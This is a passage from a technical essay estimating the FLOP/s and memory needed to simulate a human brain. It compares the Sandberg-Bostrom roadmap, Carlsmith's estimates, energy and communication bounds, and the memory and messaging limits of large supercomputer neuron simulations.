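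Simulating the average neuron's roughly 1,160 synapses takes 11,600 FLOP per step, so replacing a 4-FLOP neuron model with a 120-FLOP one adds little to the total. A neuron would need about 97 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments to require as much computation as its synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom report that synapses also took up most of the computation in a 2006 simulation of 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses, even though each neuron had only about 500 synapses.

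The choice of point-neuron model therefore has little effect on C. In a time-driven count, a modeller who rejects integrate-and-fire as unrealistic can switch to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with about 1% more arithmetic. Fine dendritic structure and synapses require far more computation.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from integrate-and-fire neurons and changes one assumption in each row, leaving the others as they were. The totals include neurons and synapses.

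| Assumption changed | C in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| 5 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| 100 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| 1,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| Steps of 1 millisecond | 1.0 × 10^18 |
| Steps of 0.01 milliseconds | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| 10^15 synapses | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| 100 FLOP per synapse per step | 1.0 × 10^20 |

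These changes multiply when they affect the same term. With 10^15 synapses and steps of 0.01 milliseconds, C would be 10^21 FLOP/s.

The step size depends partly on biology and partly on numerical accuracy. Steps of 1 millisecond may be enough for integrate-and-fire neurons, but they round every spike to the nearest millisecond, which can disrupt patterns that depend on exact timing. A Hodgkin-Huxley program needs shorter steps because it also has to trace the shape of each brief spike. Shorter steps make a simulation more accurate, but the amount of computation rises as a power of the factor by which the steps are shortened, as Valadez Godinez, Sossa Azuela and Santiago Montero note in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*.

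Smaller steps take more arithmetic but no more memory, because the program overwrites the old values each time. Additional synapses and compartments increase both.

### The levels in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom extended this kind of count to a much wider range of detail. They adapted a list of eleven levels that John Fiala had proposed at a workshop on whole brain emulation, running from abstract modules of thought (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). The table shows the eight levels for which they estimated the computing power needed.

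| Level | What the model tracks | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in compartments | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
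| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Locations of protein complexes within cells | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, a range that excludes the level of individual molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would require level 4, 5 or 6 (10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, respectively). Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two suspected that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, but a full account of ion channels, chemical signalling inside cells and random transmitter release would probably take level 6 or deeper, in his view.

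Two of the rows appear to contain errors. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom list 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP for each and 10^3 steps per second. The product is 10^19 FLOP/s, but their table gives 10^18, and later summaries such as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeat the lower figure. For level 5, they list 10^15 compartments at 10^3 FLOP per millisecond, or 10^21 FLOP/s. Their figure of 10^22 follows only if each compartment takes 10^3 FLOP per 0.1-millisecond step. With both corrections, level 5 requires 100 times as much computing power as level 4, instead of 10,000 times. The corrected level 4 figure also matches the count of 10^19 above, because it is based on ten times as many synapses and a tenth as many steps.

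Going from level 4 to level 5 hardly increases the memory needed, because the roadmap assumes about one compartment per synapse. Level 6 needs 100 times the memory and 1,000 times the speed of level 5. It has ten times as many compartments, each with 100 chemicals, and the program updates every chemical 10^4 times per second.

That update rate may be far too high. Many chemical processes are much slower than spikes, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that gene expression, which takes minutes to hours, would not need such short steps. If the program updated the level 6 chemicals 100 times per second instead, the computing power needed would fall from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP/s. Estimates at the deeper levels therefore depend on how well a program can separate fast processes from slow ones, as well as on how much biology it includes.

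### The 2025 estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues considered only two scenarios. The simpler one has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses, and the other, which they call "moderately complex", has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and Tsodyks-Markram synapses. They counted operations as Skocik and Long had done, assumed 16-bit arithmetic, and multiplied by estimates of the number of neurons and synapses. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, lists the requirements for a human brain as about 10 exaFLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory.

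Ten exaFLOP/s is 10^19 FLOP/s, the same as the time-driven count. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic but is little evidence about the brain, because both figures come from multiplying similar estimates. The memory figure is plausible too. At 4 bytes per variable, 1 to 3 petabytes would hold between 2.5 and 7.5 variables for each of 10^14 synapses, and the alpha-function synapse needs three (x, g and its weight). Storing which neuron each synapse connects to would add 0.4 petabytes at the 4 bytes per synapse that Sandberg and Bostrom allow.

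For a mouse brain, the website gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, which is 50 to 100 times the full report's figure of 0.1 petaFLOP/s. The website's figure may assume time-driven simulation and the report's event-driven simulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to reduce the requirement by a couple of orders of magnitude. If so, the human estimate of 10 exaFLOP/s is also time-driven, because it is roughly the website's mouse figure multiplied by 1,200, the ratio of human to mouse neurons.

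Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, so the simulated brain could not form lasting memories. Both also leave out glial cells and neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter how whole populations of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that the more complex scenario is not an upper limit, since realistic neurons might require hundreds of compartments. They also exclude the computation needed to fit a model's parameters to experimental data, because nobody has good general estimates of it.

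A simulation can leave out a mechanism without making C much too low. Neuromodulators, for example, spread through the fluid between cells, and a program could track them on a grid of cubes. A brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 × 10^12 cubes with sides of 10 micrometres. (Sandberg and Bostrom give 1.4 × 10^18, which is the number of cubes with sides of 0.1 micrometres.) Tracking 100 substances in each cube, with 10 FLOP per substance and 100 updates per second, would take 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That adds about 1% to the time-driven estimate, before counting the substances' effects on each cell. Finding out where the receptors are and what each substance does to them would be much harder than doing these calculations.

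### Carlsmith's lower count

In 2020 Carlsmith arrived at a much lower range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls his approach the mechanistic method, and summarises it in an article for the funder Open Philanthropy. It asks how much computation would reproduce the signals that the brain's cells send to one another. A process inside a cell needs modelling only if it changes those signals, and even then a summary of its effects may be enough. The total has three parts:

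**C = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling**

The first part covers spikes, synapses and whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith starts from 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, where 1 FLOP covers adding a weight and the rest allows for complications, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. To determine when neurons fire, he allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. With about 10^11 neurons, this also comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper per-neuron figure is roughly what a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with one compartment requires, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more than necessary.

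Carlsmith has less evidence about learning. He argues that several models of it would fit within the same range and that many of the processes are slow, which should limit the computation they need. The remaining signals include chemicals that diffuse between cells, electric fields and signals from glial cells. He accepts that these may matter for what the brain does, but doubts that they add much computation, because they are slower, less precisely aimed, less common or less clearly relevant than spikes. The neuromodulator calculation above supports his view for at least one mechanism.

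The main reason his count is lower is that he counts synaptic events instead of time steps. In the time-driven count each synapse costs 10 FLOP 10,000 times a second. In Carlsmith's it costs 1 to 100 FLOP between once every ten seconds and once a second. A formula that Sandberg and Bostrom take from a 2007 review by Romain Brette and colleagues shows how much this matters. It gives the cost of one second of biological time for a program that updates every neuron at every step but handles a synapse only when a spike crosses it:

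**cost = U × N / dt + S × F × N × p**

N is the number of neurons, dt the time step in seconds, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. U is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to update a neuron once, and S is the number needed to pass a spike through one synapse. For 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with 10^14 synapses in total, 0.1-millisecond steps, one spike per second per neuron and 1 FLOP per synaptic event, the neurons require 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the synapses 10^14 FLOP/s. The total is about 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is almost 3,000 times lower than 10^19 and well within Carlsmith's range. Updating neurons now accounts for nearly all the operations, so the choice of neuron model matters again.

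Both counts can therefore be right. The lower one applies if a program has nothing to calculate for a synapse between spikes, or can work out any changes afterwards. The higher one applies if each synapse has a state that changes continuously and affects the cell in ways that this shortcut cannot reproduce.

Carlsmith also has a different goal, which is to find out how much computing power is enough to do the tasks a human brain can do. He does not require the machine's internal dynamics to resemble the brain's, so he can allow shortcuts that would not be acceptable in an emulation, or in a simulation meant to share the brain's functional organisation.

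Carlsmith says the true figure could be above his range if very precise spike timing matters, if dendrites or learning need more arithmetic, or if synapses need updating at every time step. One artificial neural network trained to imitate a single detailed neuron is so large that using it for every neuron would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. The true figure could be below his range if groups of neurons behave so similarly that modelling each one is wasteful, or if evolution left the brain with an inefficient design. He finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. Overall, he considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole. His reasons for going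 lower are also weaker for an emulation, because it has to reproduce the brain's dynamics, including any redundancy and inefficiency.

### How much detail is enough

A level of detail is enough if a simpler description can summarise how everything below it affects the levels above. Physicists call this scale separation. They can predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following every atom, but they cannot predict turbulence accurately without following the small eddies, because these keep influencing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one such level above the smallest scale. Otherwise, a whole-brain emulation would have to simulate the brain at that scale.

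Some evidence suggests that the cut-off is no higher than single neurons. Stimulating one neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, which would be hard to explain if only the average activity of large groups mattered. This counts against level 3, but it does not show that a model must include processes inside the neuron.

The case for simulating the inside of neurons rests largely on dendrites and synaptic chemistry. A dendritic branch that produces its own local spikes can combine inputs in ways that a point neuron cannot. A synapse may contain thousands of kinds of protein, some in such small numbers that chance affects how they react. But Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2006 review suggesting that many of these reactions may be redundant ways of carrying out a few core functions, such as triggering a change and maintaining it. They also cite another review from that year,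 which found that models with a few compartments can perform most computations of known biological importance, with the possible exception of some dendritic processing. If these reviews are right, a few variables per synapse and a few compartments per neuron would be enough, and the time-driven estimate would stay close to 10^19 FLOP/s.

Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about how much detail a model needs. Electrophysiologists, who record from cells, generally prefer models with ion channels, while theoreticians typically prefer simple ones, according to *How Good are Neuron Models?*. Adding detail does not guarantee accuracy. *Is realistic neuronal modeling realistic?* (2016) ran three simple computational tests on three published compartment models of the same type of cortical neuron, and concluded that such models work poorly outside the specific problems they were designed for.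 Each additional channel or compartment adds parameters that modelers have to measure or guess, and different sets of parameters can produce the same recorded output. A level 5 model with guessed parameters could need 100 times as much computing power as a level 4 model and simulate the brain no more accurately.

This is a weakness of present data and does not prove that the details are unimportant. A simple model may also match recordings of a cell in the laboratory but fail when the cell receives thousands of inputs at once. Michael Andregg, who works on computing hardware, suggested at a 2023 workshop that emulating a human brain may need less computing power than people assume, especially if simulating its circuits is enough. Whether it is enough remains in dispute.

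A five-second simulation can leave out some mechanisms that a longer one would need. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation without any synaptic change would probably be like a severely confused person who cannot form new memories. But they note that working memory may depend on ongoing activity, and a person who will not remember the last five seconds can still be conscious during them. Gene expression is too slow to matter over that time, and a modeller could hold some neuromodulators at fixed levels. However, the model should include short-term changes at synapses, which happen over milliseconds to seconds. This favours something like Zanichelli and colleagues' more complex scenario over their simpler one, though both need a similar order of computing power.

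Researchers could test where the cut-off lies by simulating a small animal in great detail, then removing mechanisms one at a time and comparing the results with recordings from the living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with detailed data from roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies for this reason. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect the first emulations to need more detail than later ones, because their builders will not yet know what they can safely omit. Such tests would measure activity and behaviour, and the roadmap sets aside the question of what would make an emulation conscious. The tests would help a great deal in answering that question on Chalmers's functionalist view, but much less on Seth's view or IIT's.

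## Checking the count by other routes

An estimate based on counting neurons and synapses will be wrong if it assumes the wrong amount of arithmetic for each one. Other methods start from programs that already do part of the brain's work, from the brain's energy supply, or from the communication between its cells. Carlsmith used them to check his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. These methods mostly estimate the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities, which may be far less than it takes to simulate the brain.

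### Scaling up from a single task

The functional method starts with a task that both a program and a known part of the brain can do. If the program needs F FLOP/s and that part makes up a fraction s of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is F / s.

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting differences in light across one patch of the image or over time. Moravec (1998) treats these reports as edge and motion detections. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each detection, and the retina processes about ten images per second:

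**100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second**

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec arrived at 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. The result depends on how one measures size. He had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10^13, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Carlsmith compared the two by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and found the brain to be between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as large as the retina. If one instruction is equivalent to about one FLOP, that range gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.

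Moravec's figure also leaves out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating an object's motion, signaling that an expected flash did not come, and adapting to different light levels. Carlsmith therefore looked at two neural networks trained to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells. One, based on salamander cells, would need about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell if it covered 2,500 cells at once. The other, based on primate cells, would need about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell if each cell required its own copy of the network. For a million cells, this comes to 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

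These figures are 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's for the same piece of tissue. Carlsmith considers them weak evidence, because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and neighbouring cells might share much of the calculation. Some of the difference may also arise because Moravec's programs only detect edges and motion, while the networks predict when individual cells fire.

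The engineer Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with language tasks. Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler assumed that the same task occupies at least 0.1% of the brain, which implies at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A Google translation system that handled one sentence per second needed 10^11 FLOP/s, and he matched it to 1% of the brain, which gives 10^13. AI Impacts quotes his conclusion that computers running at 10^15 FLOP/s "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain". The percentages are rough judgements, though. If speech recognition took up 0.001% of the brain, the first estimate would rise to 10^14.

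Carlsmith's own comparison uses EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, and running the network at that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. A 2019 study of monkeys gives some reason to compare such networks with the visual cortex, the brain region that processes signals from the eyes. In that study, a network trained to classify images accounted for about 52% of the explainable variation in spiking in the first visual area of the cortex.

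Carlsmith then had to guess how much of the brain's capacity goes into this kind of task, and how much more computation a network would need to match people fully. Image classifiers often fail on photographs unlike those they trained on, and some dropped roughly 40 to 45 percentage points in performance on a more realistic test. The table shows his guesses and the results.

| Estimate | Share of the brain's capacity | Increase in the network's computation | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
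|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

He calls the guesses "very made-up". The visual cortex does much besides naming objects, and in mice its activity also reflects how the animal is moving. Assigning a percentage may make no sense, and he compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimate also depends on which program is used. A network that also locates each object in the picture needs 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2, while a more efficient classifier would lower the estimate even if we had learned nothing new about the brain.

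### The energy limit

The limit method uses a law of physics, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing a bit forces two possible states of a computer into one, which lowers the computer's entropy by k × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and at temperature T this requires releasing k × T × ln 2 of heat. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is

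**1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit**

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. Even if all of that went into erasing bits, it could erase no more than

**20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second**

An ordinary FLOP erases bits because it turns two numbers into one, and the original two can't be recovered from the result. If each FLOP erased only one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 10^21. Existing designs for digital multipliers erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which lowers it to about 10^19.

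These limits apply to computers, and the brain may not work like one. A machine that keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs can, in theory, do complicated calculations while erasing almost nothing. Using the limit as an upper bound on the computing needed to match the brain requires assuming that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to replace that operation.

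Carlsmith finds both assumptions plausible, mainly because the brain seems to use far more energy than the minimum. A single spike in the cortex releases 10 billion to 100 billion times k × T. The brain's cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the whole brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. If every operation worth one FLOP takes at least one molecule, 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s is enough. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very confident that each operation takes at least ten molecules, which would reduce the figure to 2 × 10^19. Carlsmith points out that this argument hardly needs Landauer's principle, since it relies on how much energy the brain's parts actually use.

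*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Jacob Cannell's analysis in *Brain Efficiency* of how close the brain comes to the limit. Cannell rejects the claim that the brain uses about a million times the minimum energy. He argues that a synapse multiplies and adds analog signals, which takes far more energy than flipping a binary switch even in the best case. The dispute makes little difference to the upper bound, because 20 watts can power far fewer than 7 × 10^21 operations per second if the brain wastes most of its energy or if each operation unavoidably needs a lot of it.

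The bound does not apply to simulating the brain's physical processes. Calculating the motion of every molecule in a glass of water would take an enormous number of FLOP, although the water uses no power and computes nothing. Likewise, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^25 FLOP/s for a model with metabolites and transmitters can be over 1,000 times the limit without conflicting with Landauer's principle.

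### Counting signals between neurons

The communication method starts from how much information moves around the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer test in which the machine searches a huge random network and counts the connections it follows. Applied to the brain, each neuron is a point in the network, each synapse is a connection, and each spike that reaches a synapse follows one connection:

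**(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × (0.1 to 2) spikes per second = (0.18 to 6.4) × 10^14 TEPS**

The best supercomputer at the time reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS on this test, so *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) estimated that the brain was from roughly as powerful as that machine to thirty times as powerful.

To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers. The median machine followed 1.9 billion connections per second for every teraFLOP/s of computing speed, or about one connection per 530 FLOP. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

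This check is less independent than it seems, because the TEPS figure is the number of synaptic events per second and so relies on the same uncertain synapse counts and firing rates as Carlsmith's main estimate. The only new input is the 530 FLOP per event, compared with the 1 to 100 that he allows. That number reflects the design of eight computers, and the balance between calculation and communication in computers has changed over time. The converted figure is better read as the size of supercomputer that could handle the brain's communication, even if much of its arithmetic capacity went unused.

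The TEPS figure itself is more useful for simulation. AI Impacts describes it as a lower bound on the communication a computer needs to simulate a brain, including its connections and spikes. The test networks have about 32 connections per point instead of the brain's several thousand, but AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little.

Christiano suggested comparing the brain's communication with that of the V100, a graphics processor that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. He estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If computing speed is roughly proportional to communication capacity, the brain's would be 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Comparing memory gives a much higher figure. Carlsmith calculates that storing one byte for each synapse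 would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

### Matching abilities or simulating a brain

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s can match human abilities, and he puts the chance that this takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Both estimates assume that someone can write suitable software. He relies most on his count of neurons and synapses, and treats the vision comparison as weak evidence that this count is not much too low. He defines a task as a relationship between inputs and outputs, and explicitly excludes conscious experience from the definition.

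Mental arithmetic shows how much this leaves out. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head takes a great deal of brain activity, but a computer can do it in a single FLOP without reproducing any of that activity.

Computer chips show the same gap between the computing a device performs and the computing needed to simulate its parts. A V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times per second. Simulating it with one FLOP per transistor per tick would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 200,000 times as many as the chip performs. Carlsmith also describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, an early microprocessor, that used about a million ticks of a modern computer's clock for each tick of the original's. He gives these examples as a reason to think that counting a brain's parts overstates the computing needed to match its abilities. Simulating the parts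 themselves, however, would still take the larger amount of computing.

Moravec acknowledges this in *ripples and puddles*. His estimate of 10^14 calculations per second assumes that a few hundred thousand of them can do the job of a few hundred neurons, or roughly 1,000 per neuron. Simulating even a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 40,000 FLOP/s with 0.1-millisecond steps. He writes that representing every neuron would require more computing, "maybe a lot", but would also simplify the programmer's job. With good neuron models and a wiring diagram, the programmer wouldn't have to invent an efficient algorithm for each thing the brain does.

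The functional figures therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on C for a brain simulation. C could be higher because reproducing the brain's dynamics may take much more computing than matching its abilities. It could also be lower, since the figures estimate what would be enough and a better program might need much less. Christiano thinks the brain already performs some tasks about as efficiently as possible, using most of its resources. If so, there is less room for better programs, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

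If consciousness depended only on abilities, anything able to do what a person does would be conscious, and the functional figures would be an upper limit on the computing power a conscious program needs. That assumption is much stronger than Chalmers's functionalism, which also requires the brain's internal organisation. It is also incompatible with IIT and Seth's biological view.

Carlsmith gives separate probabilities for a program closer to a simulation. It must have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role in performing tasks as the neuron or synapse does in the brain.

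| Minimum FLOP/s needed | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Under 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| Over 10^21 | 5% |

The time-driven count of 10^19 FLOP/s falls in the range to which he assigns a 20% probability. His probabilities refer to the program that would meet the conditions with the least computing power, even if it relies on undiscovered shortcuts. The conditions are also looser than those for an emulation, because the units only have to play roughly the right roles, without reproducing each neuron's voltage or exact spike timing.

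## Converting operations into supercomputer time

Converting an operation count into machine time requires the utilisation u as well as the peak speed P. Manufacturers publish P, but measuring u requires running the program. For large brain models u can be near 1%, so an estimate based on P alone can be about 100 times too short.

### The CerebroSim run

CerebroSim ran at 24.44 petaFLOP/s on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, about 1.1% of their peak, or 1.3 teraFLOP/s per node. On the main ranking test, which involves solving linear equations, each node averaged 97 teraFLOP/s, 73 times the rate of the brain simulation, based on the total in Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026).

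The size of the run explains little of the low utilisation. When Feng and colleagues ran CerebroSim on 144 nodes, it sustained 0.21 petaFLOP/s, or 1.2% of peak. Going to 18,432 nodes, with the same amount of work per node, reduced the speed per node by only another 9%. This suggests that most of the loss comes from the work inside each node rather than from communication between nodes. CerebroSim is also not unusually inefficient. Feng and colleagues cite a simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer that reached an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s on 145,728 nodes. Each Fugaku node peaks at about 3.4 teraFLOP/s, so that simulation's utilisation was about 1.5%.

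The calculations took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds at every machine size, but the text of the paper does not give the biological time they covered, so the slowdown factor is unknown. The operation count is not enough to work out that time. The full run performed 7 to 8 × 10^19 FLOP at 24.44 petaFLOP/s. That would cover 7 or 8 seconds of activity if the program needed 10^19 FLOP per simulated second, as in the time-driven count, or about six hours if it needed 3.5 × 10^15, the figure for a program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive. Six hours is hard to believe, since the model would have run about seven times faster than a brain, but the simulated time could be almost anywhere between the two.

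The length of the time step is easier to guess, and is probably 0.1 milliseconds. Spikes in CerebroSim take an average of 75.7 steps to arrive. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, that is a biologically reasonable delay of 7.6 milliseconds, but with steps of 1 millisecond it would be an implausible 76 milliseconds.

### Reading memory

How long a processor waits for data depends largely on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it loads from memory. Multiplying it by the memory bandwidth, the bytes the memory can deliver per second, gives the highest speed the program can reach. The highest possible utilisation is therefore

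**u = arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth / peak speed**

Each LineShine node has two processors, each with a small, fast memory that delivers about 4 terabytes per second. A program must perform about 15 FLOP for every byte it gets from this memory to keep the node's arithmetic units busy at 120.6 teraFLOP/s. The linear equations test can do this because it uses each number many times before discarding it.

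Processing a spike at a synapse is close to the opposite extreme. The processor reads perhaps 16 bytes describing the synapse, reads the target neuron's 8-byte running total, adds the weight and writes the total back. That is 1 FLOP for 32 bytes, which limits utilisation to 0.2%. Updating an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 FLOP and moves about 24 bytes, which limits utilisation to 1.1%. CerebroSim's 1.1% is about what to expect from a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory. The exact match is partly luck, because real programs store more variables and keep some of them close to the processor.

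These limits assume that the processor reads memory in order. Synapses from the same sending neuron can be stored next to each other, but their targets are scattered. Processors fetch memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, so a program that needs only 8 of those bytes wastes the other 56. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) describes the access pattern as practically random. The study used NEST, a common simulator of point neurons, and gave each process (a copy of the program with its own share of the network) the same number of neurons. The time for delivering spikes almost quadrupled between 2 and 512 processes. With 2 processes, a neuron with 10,000 targets has 5,000 on each, so the program can read a long run of neighbouring entries. With 512 processes, the neuron has about 20 targets on each, so the program keeps jumping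 to a new place in memory.

FLOP counts mislead in other fields for the same reason. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared two language models of similar size, BERT-Base and GPT-2, which need about the same number of FLOP to process a text. GPT-2 took much longer because it produces one word-piece at a time and reloads its parameters for each.

More biological detail usually means more memory traffic too. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) models mathematically how three published brain simulations use a computer. Simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron moves about 8 kilobytes of data per millisecond of biological time, while simulating a detailed compartment neuron moves about 59 megabytes. To run the cortex's 16 billion neurons in real time, the simple version would need 1.3 × 10^17 bytes per second, about 70% of the combined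 bandwidth of LineShine's fast memory. The detailed version would need about 5,200 times that combined bandwidth. These figures are extrapolated from models of small pieces of cortex, but they show that C understates the gap between simple and detailed neurons if it counts only arithmetic.

### Sending messages and waiting for them

Processes must also send spikes to each other. CerebroSim's messages average only 357 bytes, which is too small to use the links efficiently, and a rough calculation shows why. Feng and colleagues ran 16 processes on each node, or 294,912 in all, so each handled about 292,000 neurons. If those neurons fire once per second, about 29 of them fire in a step of 0.1 milliseconds. If each spike takes 12 bytes for the neuron's number, the timing and some addressing, the message is about 350 bytes long. Doubling the number of nodes would halve the size of each message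 and increase the number of messages.

Each process also sends messages to about 19,000 others on average, and some send to nearly 92,000. The load is uneven because some brain regions are more active and more densely connected. Messages in the run ranged from empty to 53,320 bytes.

In an ordinary time-driven simulation, no process can start the next stage until it has received every spike that might affect its neurons, so every process has to wait for the slowest one. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, measured the effect in a model of a marmoset's cortex with 9.7 million neurons. On 174 nodes, a simulator called CORTEX spent more than 70% of its running time on communication and waiting. With NEST, adding nodes slowed the same simulation from 72 seconds on 58 nodes to 295 seconds on 174. Dividing C by the peak speed would have predicted 24 seconds for the larger machine.

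In Cremonesi and Schürmann's analysis, the main limit on large simulations was latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives. Bandwidth was never the main limit, so faster links would not necessarily help. LineShine's latency is at least 1.07 microseconds per message. If 294,912 processes synchronize in the fewest possible rounds, with the number that have exchanged information doubling each round, they need 19 rounds, or about 20 microseconds. In a real-time simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps, that is a fifth of each step, not counting the time spent sending spikes or waiting for slower processes. In a simulation running 100 times slower than real time, 20 microseconds would hardly matter.

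Cremonesi and Schürmann also found that time spent waiting for messages can remove most of the speed advantage of a simpler model. On a small cluster, they predicted that integrate-and-fire neurons would run about 10,000 times faster than detailed ones. On a large cluster with few neurons per process, the difference could fall below a factor of ten, because both programs spent much of their time waiting. Replacing detailed neurons with simple ones, without changing anything else, may therefore save far less time than expected from the operation count.

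### How memory sets the size of the machine

A simulation also has to fit in the computer's memory. The version of the NEST simulator described in *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight* (2021) uses 64 bits for a synapse's weight and 24 for its delay, or 11 bytes. Identifying a synapse's target among 86 billion neurons takes another 37 bits, which rounds up to 5 bytes. At 16 bytes each, 10^14 synapses need 1.6 petabytes.

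A working program needs more memory than that, because it also stores lists of where to send spikes and needs temporary space to build the network. Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte graphics processor, or about 25 bytes per synapse. The table converts these figures into LineShine nodes. The machine has 22,680 nodes, each with 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory.

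| What the memory holds | Bytes per synapse | Total for 10^14 synapses | Nodes needed, all memory | Nodes needed, fast memory only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and delay | 11 | 1.1 petabytes | 1,900 | 17,200 |
| Weight, delay and target | 16 | 1.6 petabytes | 2,800 | 25,000 |
| Everything, at Golosio and colleagues' density | 25 | 2.5 petabytes | 4,300 | 39,000 |

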